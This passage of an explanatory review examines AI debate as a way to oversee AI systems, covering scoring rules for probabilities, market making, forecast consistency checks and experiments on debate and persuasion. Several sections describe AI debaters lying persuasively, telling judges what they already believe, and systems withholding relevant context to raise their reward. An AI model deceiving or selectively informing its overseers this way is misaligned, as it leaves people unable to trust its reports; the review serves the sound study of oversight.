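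In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for a substitute for truth to measure on such questions. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, along with contested opinions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their stances repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's stance was stable. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. A later paper by Carro and colleagues describes this as the only debate experiment that doesn't rely on questions with known answers.

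Since neither side of these questions is known to be true, Carro and colleagues counted a debater as lying if it argued against its own stance. All four models had higher chess-style ratings when they argued for their own stance. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The evidence for this is weak, because the judge may simply have shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side of a given question in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing and whichever sides they took. The debaters also seem to have had similar values. For example, they always put obeying the law above keeping a promise. In one scenario, a personal trainer has to decide whether to exaggerate their certifications to a client who asks about them. A model that argues for honesty there is defending its own view, which almost any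 judge would share. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, but they didn't measure those beliefs.

Two of their other results are more troubling for debate. Models rarely chose to argue against their own side by default, but when the researchers told a model that the judge had opposing values, it often defended the judge's side instead. In the usual form of debate each side picks its own answer, so on questions of value a debater may learn to tell judges what they already think. And when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own stance as clearer and more relevant, even though those arguments tended to lose.

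A developer can avoid some of these disputes by stating the standard in the question. People's answers to "Which patient should the hospital treat first?" depend on their worldview, but doctors can estimate the answer to "Which patient should it treat first if the aim is to save the most years of life?" Someone still has to choose the aim outside the debate.

### Whether judges can be trusted on philosophy

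People disagree about whether philosophical questions have right answers, so it is unclear whether a verdict on one would reflect a shared bias or a worldview. This came up in a long exchange under the post presenting the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, mainly between Wei Dai and Irving, a co-author of the post.

Dai worried that debate would push judges towards questions unlike any they had considered. People either give confused answers to such questions or reason about them philosophically, which takes a long time. The safety case proposes keeping the questions asked in deployment similar to those in training, but Dai replied that judges could meet unfamiliar questions during training too. Dai also thinks people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Philosophers in rival traditions have disagreed confidently for generations. Dai hopes humanity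 makes progress when left to itself, but fears the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure", and debaters trained to win would apply a lot of it.

Irving broadly agreed with the concern but thought it less likely to be fatal. He wants protocols that detect when a question is too far from the questions people judge well and then report uncertainty. This is the aim of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He also suggested formalizing part of a subject so that software can do some of the checking. Dai answered that formal theories of rational choice and of prediction had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed.

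Irving compared such philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a large and fairly well-known range. Debaters might not be able to convince a judge of its replacement, but they could convince the judge that a question lies outside the range where anyone has tested the old theory. The judge would then decline to answer. Irving conceded that this limits the AI system's uses, and that the limit is acceptable only if nobody needs perfect answers to survive, as people might in a contest between hostile AI systems. Dai objected that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories hold.

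Another participant in the exchange thought Dai was treating two problems as one. Some questions have answers that take a lot of work to find, and debate has to handle these in technical subjects too. Other questions, in which the commenter included ethics and decision theory, have no answer until people deliberate about what they want. A bad choice on these questions could waste most of the future's value, but the commenter didn't consider that a fault in debate.

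Irving's proposal replaces the original leaf with a claim about whether the question lies inside the tested range. In physics this is nearly a matter of fact, because experimenters record the speeds and energies they have tried. Warnings can also come early, as Michelson and Morley's result did 18 years before Einstein's theory, though a judge in 1880 had no such warning. In philosophy nobody keeps a comparable record of where intuition has failed, so deciding whether to trust it on a new question is another judgement call, open to the same bias. Dai's objection therefore seems strong for philosophy, while Irving's answer is more convincing for technical questions, and the safety case is limited to those.

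## When the disputed claim is a forecast or a probability

Many technical disputes are about a probability rather than a yes-or-no question. Two engineers may agree on how a dam works but disagree about the chance that a flood will overtop it next year. A debater's probability can be wrong by a little or a lot, and a judge who only names a winner cannot account for the size of the error.

### Why exaggeration wins

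Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98 percent chance of being true. Bob, who is honest, says 98 percent, and Alice says 99.99 percent. A judge who picks the debater whose figure was closer to the outcome will pick Alice whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98 percent of the time. The truth advantage is minus 96 points, although the judge has made no mistake.

The same thing happens with less certain events. If an event has a 60 percent chance, a debater who calls it certain wins six times in ten against one who says 60 percent. Both debaters would therefore learn to call any event certain if it is more likely than not.

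In 2018 Irving and colleagues described a more general form of this problem. A Go player who is behind will start a large, risky fight, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Similarly, a losing debater could gain from making misleading statements. They suggested that the judge give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of that score, although this is harder for the judge than naming a winner.

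Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to score the stated probabilities and train the debaters to raise their average score instead of their number of wins. Under the logarithmic rule, which the New York University study also used to score its judges, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, in units called nats.

| What happens | Chance | Bob's score (98 percent) | Alice's score (99.99 percent) | Bob's lead |
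|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 98 percent | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| The event does not occur | 2 percent | −3.912 | −9.210 | +5.298 |

Bob's average lead is

0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298 = 0.086 nats.

Alice still comes out ahead 98 percent of the time, but her rare losses outweigh her gains. Bob gets his highest average score by saying 98 percent. A rule is called strictly proper if, whatever the true probability, reporting it gives a higher average score than reporting any other figure. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) established that the Brier score is also strictly proper, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. But under the Brier score, Bob's average lead would be only 0.0004, the square of the gap between the two figures, and training might not pick up so small a difference.

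Under the logarithmic rule, a debater who says 100 percent and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity, so a developer would have to limit how extreme a report can be. It also takes many events for honest reporting to score reliably higher. There is an even chance that 34 such events all occur, in which case Alice finishes ahead.

### A score needs an outcome

To compute these scores, the developer has to find out whether the event occurred. For tomorrow's weather, that means waiting a day. But some probability estimates concern events decades away, the results of actions that nobody ends up taking, or past events that left no record.

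One substitute for the outcome is the judge's own belief at the end of the debate. Let *j* be the probability the judge ends with and *q* the probability a debater reports, and score the report as if the event occurred with probability *j*:

S(*q*) = *j* ln *q* + (1 − *j*) ln(1 − *q*)

S(*j*) − S(*q*) = *j* ln(*j*/*q*) + (1 − *j*) ln((1 − *j*)/(1 − *q*)) ≥ 0

The difference is zero only when *q* equals *j*, so the best report is whatever the judge believes. The true probability does not appear in the formula. A debater who is unsure what the judge will believe does best to report the average of the possibilities. Either way, the debaters learn to predict what the judge will believe.

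If an event has a 98 percent chance of happening and the judge ends up assigning it 60 percent, an honest report of 98 percent scores 0.90 nats less than a report of 60 percent. This loss is ten times what Bob gained from honesty when the developer could look up the outcome.

Bob may be able to persuade the judge to raise the probability to 98 percent before the developer computes the score, in which case he loses nothing by being honest. But for a forecast, single-step verifiability requires the judge to reach the right probability, which is much harder than choosing correctly between yes and no.

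### Differences of a few points

Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest physics argument and found that the judge's probabilities would have to be precise. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. They noted that judges would often have to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

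The logarithmic rule gives a similar threshold. If "about 100 percent" means 99.9 percent, the judge's belief must be above 98.9 percent for the honest debater to score better than one who says 96 percent. If it means 99.99 percent, the threshold is 99.3 percent. A judge who is 97 percent sure of a true step therefore rewards the debater who wrongly doubts it. People's probability estimates are seldom accurate at this level, and the judges in the New York University study were overconfident even at 95 percent.

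Small doubts also add up over a long argument. If a conclusion needs fourteen steps and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has a chance of

0.95¹⁴ = 0.49.

If each step in an argument is 96 percent likely to hold given the earlier ones, the chance that they all hold falls to about 50 percent after seventeen steps. A dishonest debater can make a sound conclusion look only 50 percent likely while disagreeing with the honest debater by no more than about five points on any step. The judge would have to tell 95 percent from nearly 100 percent at whichever step the debate reached.

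Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps being true. Suppose Alice supports her answer with claims A and B, and Bob knows that they can't both be true but not which is false. If he gives each a 50 percent chance, multiplying gives a 25 percent chance that both are true, though he knows the chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters condition their answers to one side's questions on that side's earlier answers. Bob then gives A a 50 percent chance, and B no chance if A is true.

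Conditioning lets Bob state what he knows, but it doesn't help him find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In the earlier example of four logical claims, exactly one of which is false, his conditional probabilities are 75, 67, 50 and 0 percent, and their product is correctly zero. With a thousand claims, the first gets 99.9 percent, and only the last nine get less than 90 percent. The false claim is almost certainly an earlier one, where Bob's probability hardly differs from Alice's.

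Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence raise a related problem, because none of their points needs to be certain. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### Noise that the liar chooses

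Some forecasts come from simulating a process step by step, with a random element at each step. For a process without randomness, the 2018 protocol works as it does for counting primes. The debaters repeatedly halve the process until they disagree about a single step. When the steps are random, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the overall result is extremely improbable, as in the earlier example of a fair coin that always lands heads.

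Suppose a reservoir's level rises or falls by one centimetre a day with equal probability, and the reservoir overflows if the level rises 30 centimetres. Alice presents a run of 100 days with 65 rises and 35 falls, so the reservoir overflows. The chance of 65 or more rises is less than 1 in 500. But Bob can dispute only one day, and on any given day a rise is as likely as a fall. The judge correctly finds the step plausible, and Alice wins.

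Irving and colleagues considered several replies that Bob might make:

- He could point to a quantity that the noise should have left nearly unchanged. Here he would count the rises and say there should be about 50. They doubt that a telltale quantity of this kind exists in general.
- He could present a different run, equally plausible, in which the reservoir doesn't overflow. This shows that a single run can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against an honest Alice by presenting a rare run of his own.
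- The question could specify the random numbers in advance. There would then be one right answer, but in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, no practical AI system could learn to predict it.

The problem stayed open until doubly-efficient debate solved it for steps that depend on human judgement, by having the two debaters choose each random number jointly.

After this change, Alice can no longer choose the noise, but she still states the probability at each step, and the judge has to check it. When the probability is the share of people who would give a certain verdict, the judge can estimate it by asking many people. For the reservoir, the judge could look up how often the level rose on similar days in the past, but the debaters may disagree about which days count as similar, which is a judgement call. For a one-off event, the judge has no such record to look up.

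Good forecasters may also be unable to explain their probabilities. Barnes and colleagues dropped a physics question about slinkies, the toy springs, because videos clearly showed what happens but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. They did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence that something happens but no idea why. A model that learned to forecast from patterns in large amounts of data may often be in that position.

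### Checking forecasts against one another

Even when the outcome is unknown, a developer can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. Fluri et al. (2023) proposed testing language models this way and found that GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers even to simple pairs of questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

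Suppose a forecaster gives both main parties a 60 percent chance of winning the US presidency. A trader who moves both prices to 50 percent loses 18 cents on the party that wins, since ln(0.5/0.6) is −0.18, and gains 22 cents on the party that loses, since ln(0.5/0.4) is 0.22, so the trader makes 4 cents whichever of the two parties wins. If the forecasts added up to 100 percent, no bet would guarantee a profit.

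Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions whose outcomes were already known. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

They then tried to improve a forecaster by generating related questions and adjusting its answers to make them consistent with each other. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they had optimized, but not on other checks, and it was no more accurate. Consistency seems to indicate good forecasting only when nobody trains for it, which is a bad sign for using it as a training reward.

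Consistency checks suit debate in one respect, because the leaf claim is arithmetic. A judge who knows nothing about American politics can see that two mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a 60 percent chance. Bob could question saved copies of Alice about related events and show the judge any contradiction. But, as with the hidden coin, these checks can't catch a liar whose story is complete and consistent. A debater who gives a 98 percent event a 2 percent chance, and its opposite a 98 percent chance, would pass the check.

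### Using other forecasters as the outcome

Another approach is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and co-authors proposed in 2021. It scores forecasters on how accurately they predict the forecasts of a separate group. A forecaster who expects that group to be honest and well informed has a reason to work out the true probability, because that is the best guess at what the group will forecast.

The two-line proof above still applies, with the other group's forecast in place of *j*. Any answer that both groups expect from each other is therefore stable, even if it is a popular misconception. Debaters are usually copies of one model, so each can predict the other's mistakes as easily as its insights.

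In a self-resolving prediction market, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed in 2023, participants update a shared forecast one after another until the market closes, and the last forecast serves as the outcome for scoring the earlier ones. The last participant has seen all the earlier forecasts, so they should know the most. The last forecast is a better stand-in for the outcome than a layperson's belief if the participants have information of their own to add, but copies of one model that have read the same documents have little.

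Two experiments suggest that when groups of models make forecasts, it matters a lot whether the models differ from one another. Both measured accuracy against real outcomes, and in both the models shared their reasoning without a judge or opposing sides. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and then revised its own. The group's answer was the median forecast.

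| Group | Average log loss before | Average log loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Only the change in the first row, an improvement of about 4 percent, was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for testing four conditions. Copies of one model did not improve and may have done slightly worse.

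Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies forecast the 2026 football World Cup. The models discussed each of 44 events (12 group winners and 32 knockout matches) for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a probability. The average of the agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of independent ones on 31 of the 44 events. It was statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, although the models had no news from the year before the tournament. With only 44 events, the study could have missed a modest gap between the models and the market.

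The best of the three models did better alone than the group, but it was the weakest of the three at two of the study's other tasks, so nobody could have known in advance to rely on it. The researchers also tested groups of three copies of one model on two other tasks, estimating how many disks were in a jar and reviewing papers, and discussion did not improve their results.

These results are encouraging for cases where honest forecasters bring different knowledge. But debate has to work between two copies of the same model, either of which may be lying, and neither experiment included a forecaster who gained by misleading the others.

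### Paying for changes in the judge's mind

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, accepts that a model will learn to predict the judge and trains one to do so. This model, the market maker, predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the exchange. A second model, the trader, writes whatever argument would move the judge furthest from that prediction. The two models alternate until the prediction stops changing. The developer then discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions.

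A stable prediction is meant to match what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument. If the judge would first accept a misleading claim and then reject it once someone explained the error, the market maker should predict the rejection from the start. The trader must optimize only for the reward from its next argument, because otherwise it could get more reward by releasing information in small pieces. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a falsehood if the judge finds false arguments more convincing than true ones.

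Commenters raised further problems. In one example, a judge must estimate how many of a set of coins came up heads, but can look at only one coin at a time and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If 60 of 100 coins are heads and the trader shows ten typical ones, six of them heads, the judge's estimate is 6 + 45 = 51. The market maker then does best by predicting 51, even though it has the correct answer, 60. In a debate, Alice could claim 60 and defend it by splitting the coins in half, as with the primes.

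Hubinger replied that a trader that did this would be planning beyond its next argument, which the proposal rules out. The commenter doubted that training could prevent such planning. For a similar problem, adding up a long list of numbers, Hubinger had suggested that the trader cite the market maker's own predictions for each half of the list, which the judge would add up. The commenter objected that such arguments can be circular, with the market maker's belief that 8 − 5 = 2 supporting its belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. The trader could also claim that it had picked two of 100 numbers at random, 20 and 30, so the total must be about 2,500, when it had really picked two of the largest and the total was 1,000. If some argument can always change the judge's mind, the prediction never settles.

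*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows how rewarding an AI system for changing a judge's beliefs can encourage it to leave out relevant information. In the paper's example, the judge gives an event a 10 percent chance. A persuasive claim raises this to 40 percent, and further context lowers it to 20 percent. The system knows both the claim and the context. If its reward is the improvement in the judge's expected logarithmic score, calculated from the judge's updated beliefs, the claim alone earns 0.31 nats. The claim and context together earn only 0.04, so the system withholds the context.

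Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let further copies of the system add information and to calculate all the rewards after the judge has heard everything. If one copy gives only the claim, another gains 0.09 nats by adding the context. The judge then thinks that moving from 10 to 40 percent was a mistake, and the first copy loses 0.05 nats. It would have earned 0.04 by giving the claim and the context at the start. They describe this method as a generalization of market making and show how it can fail. No copy will make a true claim if a misleading objection that is easy to raise would discredit it and answering the objection would take too much effort.

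In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a market-making loop on questions about facts, common sense and everyday ethics, with the same language model acting as both market maker and trader. The market maker revised its probability up to ten times, stopping early if its last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of one another. For the Qwen3 models, the final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, depending on the question set. The gains were smaller for other models, and two of the GPT models became less accurate on four of the five sets.

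Every question had a known answer, and none was a forecast. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both agents acted in good faith. They did not test a deceptive trader, even though the trader's instructions favour a false argument whenever it would move the market maker further than a true one.

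## What experiments on debate and persuasion measure

Gho and colleagues scored only the final answers of their market maker, and almost every experiment on debate works the same way. Researchers take a question whose answer they know, let the debaters argue, and record whether the judge picks the right side. An end-to-end experiment, which scores only the judge's final verdict or change of belief, measures how well a whole procedure works with particular debaters and judges. Single-step verifiability concerns one part of that procedure, the judge's ruling on the last disputed claim, which most researchers never ask for.

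### What a score of 76 percent leaves open

Suppose judges reach the right verdict in 76 percent of debates. In 40 percent of them, the dispute narrows to one isolated claim, and in the rest the judge relies on a general impression. Assume for now that a correct ruling on the isolated claim always leads to the right verdict. Two very different groups of judges could have produced this score.

| Judges | Right when the debate ends at a leaf | Right in the other debates | Right overall |
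|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect at the leaf | 100 percent | 60 percent | 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 76 percent |
| Poor at the leaf | 55 percent | 90 percent | 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 76 percent |

Requiring every debate to reach a leaf would raise the score of the judges who are perfect there to 100 percent and cut the score of the others to 55 percent, so a developer should require it for the first group but not the second.

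In general, if a share *f* of debates end at a leaf, and judges are right in a share *L* of those and a share *R* of the others, the overall accuracy is

A = *f* *L* + (1 − *f*) *R*.

Even when *f* is known, this is one equation with two unknowns. With A at 76 percent and *f* at 40 percent, *L* could be anything from 40 to 100 percent. A very high A would narrow the range. For the same *f*, an A of 98 percent would put *L* at 95 percent or more. But the debate experiments below mostly report accuracies between 55 and 90 percent, and their designs don't provide a value for *f*.

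Making every debate end at a leaf would not remove the ambiguity, because the debaters may reach the wrong leaf. Let *q* be the probability that the leaf they reach, if judged correctly, favours the right answer, and let *a* be the probability that the judge rules on it correctly. The verdict is right with probability

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*),

where the second term covers debates in which two mistakes cancel out. A score of 76 percent fits a perfect judge whose debaters find the right leaf 76 percent of the time, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. It equally fits debaters who always find the right leaf and a judge who misreads 24 percent of them. It also fits a judge who is right on 90 percent of leaves and debaters who find the right one 82.5 percent of the time.

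### Quotations that a program can check

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, the question set on which Guan and Hou later trained their small models. Most of its passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to read whole stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three excerpts. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Workers were more accurate with the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

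The arguments in that study did not respond to each other. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a written reply to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right about 75 percent of the time without the arguments and 72 percent with them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

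These judges could check the evidence themselves because they had the story. In the single-turn study, clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story. Later researchers hid the story from the judge, so the debaters knew things the judge could not look up. They used software to verify the quotations.

In the version of the quotation check that the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, a debater puts each quotation between tags and a program searches the story for those words. The program labels the quotation verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't, even if the debater misquoted by accident. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. In the New York University study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters were people, and the judge saw their exact quotations highlighted. They could write up to 750 characters per turn,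 including at most 250 characters of quotations, so an average debate showed the judge 3.5 percent of the story.

The theory of debate assumes that a dispute can be reduced to a claim that someone can judge without error. Quotation checking provides such a claim by design, because a program can verify that the quoted words are in the story, whatever the debaters argue. But disputes about a story are usually about what the words mean. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give the example of a debate about why a family is travelling through space. One debater says they are missionaries and quotes a character who expects to build up a good-sized community. The other says they want money and quotes the grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars. A program can confirm both quotes, but the judge still has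 to decide which one explains the journey. Nobody records that decision separately from the verdict on the whole question.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the hidden-story design with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The table compares its results with those of the two New York University studies. In consultancy, researchers assign the lone consultant the wrong answer half the time.

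| Study | Debaters | Judges | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 84 percent | 74 percent |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | People | 78 percent | 80 percent |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88 percent | 78 percent |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76 percent | 54 percent |
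| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained to win | GPT-4 Turbo, trained to judge | 77 percent | 68 percent |

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, and model judges 48 percent. The gains from debate are therefore large. Judges' accuracy rose further when the researchers selected more persuasive debaters, but fell when they selected more persuasive consultants.

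Khan and colleagues also tested how much of this depended on the quotations, using GPT-4 Turbo as debater and judge. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue and highest when they could only quote. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer, but the researchers kept the arguments because people find such debates more natural to read. They explain that without the quotation check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell. Bob could likewise lie undetected once the photograph of the cat or dog was deleted.

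Parrish and colleagues' workers had also benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. The hidden-story experiments therefore seem mainly to show that opposing debaters find relevant evidence and that judges use it well once they can trust it. This is encouraging for disputes about long documents, where a program can do the same check. Khan and colleagues note that their judges read whole transcripts, whereas in the 2018 proposal the judge has to settle only one sub-component of the debate.

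### When the judge lacks skill instead of the text

A judge may lack information, such as the contents of a story, or ability, such as the skill to do graduate chemistry. A debater can supply a missing fact in a sentence, but developers expect to face gaps in ability with very capable AI systems. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations using nine sets of questions. Three sets depended on an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, judges and debaters saw the same material. Those six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate science, and one of them used images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

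When judges could not see the article, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than they were when answering alone. Judges who could read the article did better still, so the questions were not too hard for them.

When no article was hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. In the text-only subjects, GPT-3.5 judged better after a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

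This result has two possible explanations. The judges may have been unable to check even a small step in the subject, which would count against single-step verifiability. Or the debaters may never have reduced the problem to a small step, since they had three rounds and no rule requiring them to narrow the dispute. The researchers recorded the judge's answer to the original question, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

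*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to separating them. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, on which tests or a hidden solution show whether an answer is right. A strong model proposed a solution, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged it. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five model pairs and made no difference for the other two.

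They then read transcripts to see what the judges had done. A good critic offers something specific, such as an input on which the program fails. This is effectively a leaf claim, because the judge can check it by tracing the program on that input. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 90 percent of their correct verdicts after a debate. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did so in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31 percent after a debate.

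These figures cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out judges who checked a claim and got it wrong. The New York University researchers reviewed only wrong verdicts, so their review leaves out judges who misread a quotation but still chose the right answer. Neither review gives a leaf accuracy, but together they show that researchers can study the judge's individual steps.

Elasky and colleagues also ran pilot debates on mathematics problems graded by their final answers. They suggest grading against a rubric next, to score parts of an answer as well as the whole. They say their results do not establish whether debate can break a vague judgement into smaller claims that a judge evaluates more reliably.

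### Extra rounds that change little

According to the theory, the rounds of a debate narrow the dispute, as they did when Alice miscounted the primes. If the debates in these experiments worked the same way, cutting the later rounds should have made the judges less accurate.

Additional rounds of debate mostly didn't help judges. Kenton and colleagues reduced their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse as debates went on. Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's opening statement, and in the pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time.

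Arnesen and colleagues isolated the effect of rebuttal in another way. They showed the judge arguments for both answers, written by consultants who had never seen each other's case. The judge was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent after a debate, so most of the benefit came from reading two cases side by side. Training the debaters to win raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. But the researchers found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts.

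Some evidence suggests that the number of rounds matters in other conditions. In the New York University study, which used skilled human debaters, judges stopped after a single round in 25 percent of the debates they got wrong. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiments, letting Alice answer Bob's critique improved accuracy when the researchers weakened the judge, but not in preliminary runs with the standard judge. In most of the experiments with model debaters, though, the judges were comparing opening cases, which is very different from ruling on the last claim in a chain.

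### Studies that score changed minds

Some researchers measure how much an exchange changes people's beliefs. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people, and many more with language models as judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false general belief that made the false statement seem more likely. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to misjudge a question about American policy towards them.

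People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, while consultancy left it about the same. The improvement is real, but people started below the 50 percent that random guessing would give. The researchers also asked some judges a different question about the same technology to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent after the debate, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When groups decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

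Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall was not statistically significant. The models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the people did and more room to get worse.

These debates were not about a hidden text, so the judges had no quotations to verify. They improved anyway, which suggests that a true account of a technology is often more convincing than a false one. The improvement does not show which claim persuaded them, or whether they judged that claim correctly.

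The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues has the same limit. The debaters drew on numbered sentences from each story and were told not to invent facts. The judges had not read the stories, so they had to trust that the debaters had followed this instruction. The researchers did not examine which piece of evidence the judges had misjudged.

Persuasion studies test single-step verifiability less directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much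 for a charity as professional canvassers.

People in these conversations didn't have to judge whether a claim was true. A policy isn't true or false, a donation doesn't settle a claim, and the persuader had no opponent. Suppose an AI system can move people 13 points towards whatever it argues for, which is about what these systems did compared with a neutral chat. If two such systems argued opposite sides of a factual question, they might cancel each other out, or the one with the true answer might win every time, so the 13-point effect is compatible with a truth advantage of either zero or 100.

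One of their findings is relevant to debate design. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the human debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Much of its advantage came from the volume of information, so a debate that ends in one short claim may reduce a persuasive debater's advantage.

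| Study | What the judge decided | What stood behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Which of two answers about a story is right | The story, open for 90 seconds |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The same | The story, within a five-minute limit |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues | The same, with the story hidden | Verified quotations |
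| Kenton and colleagues | Which of two answers is right, in nine subjects | Verified quotations in three subjects, the judge's own knowledge in the rest |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether a program or puzzle solution is right | The problem and solution, which the judge could work through |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two statements about a technology is true | The debaters' word |
| Liu and colleagues | Which suspect is guilty | Instructions to the debaters not to invent facts |
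| Hackenburg and colleagues | How far they agree with a policy, or how much to donate | The persuader's word |

None of these researchers isolated a leaf and scored the ruling on it. The experiment on Disagreement Resolution, in which the models looked for the crux themselves, also scored only the final answer. Two earlier projects reduced debates to a final claim. Barnes and colleagues had judges rule on the final round of their physics debates, but used those debates to find faults in the rules. Guan and Hou had larger models rule on leaves, then trained the estimator with those rulings as ground truth.

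### Why researchers test debate this way

End-to-end experiments are much easier to score than tests of single steps, because the claims that debaters generate during a debate have no answer key. In the hard part of QuALITY, most people get a question wrong after 45 seconds with the story, and everyone who reads it without a time limit gets it right. These questions give researchers both an answer key and a gap in knowledge between judge and expert.

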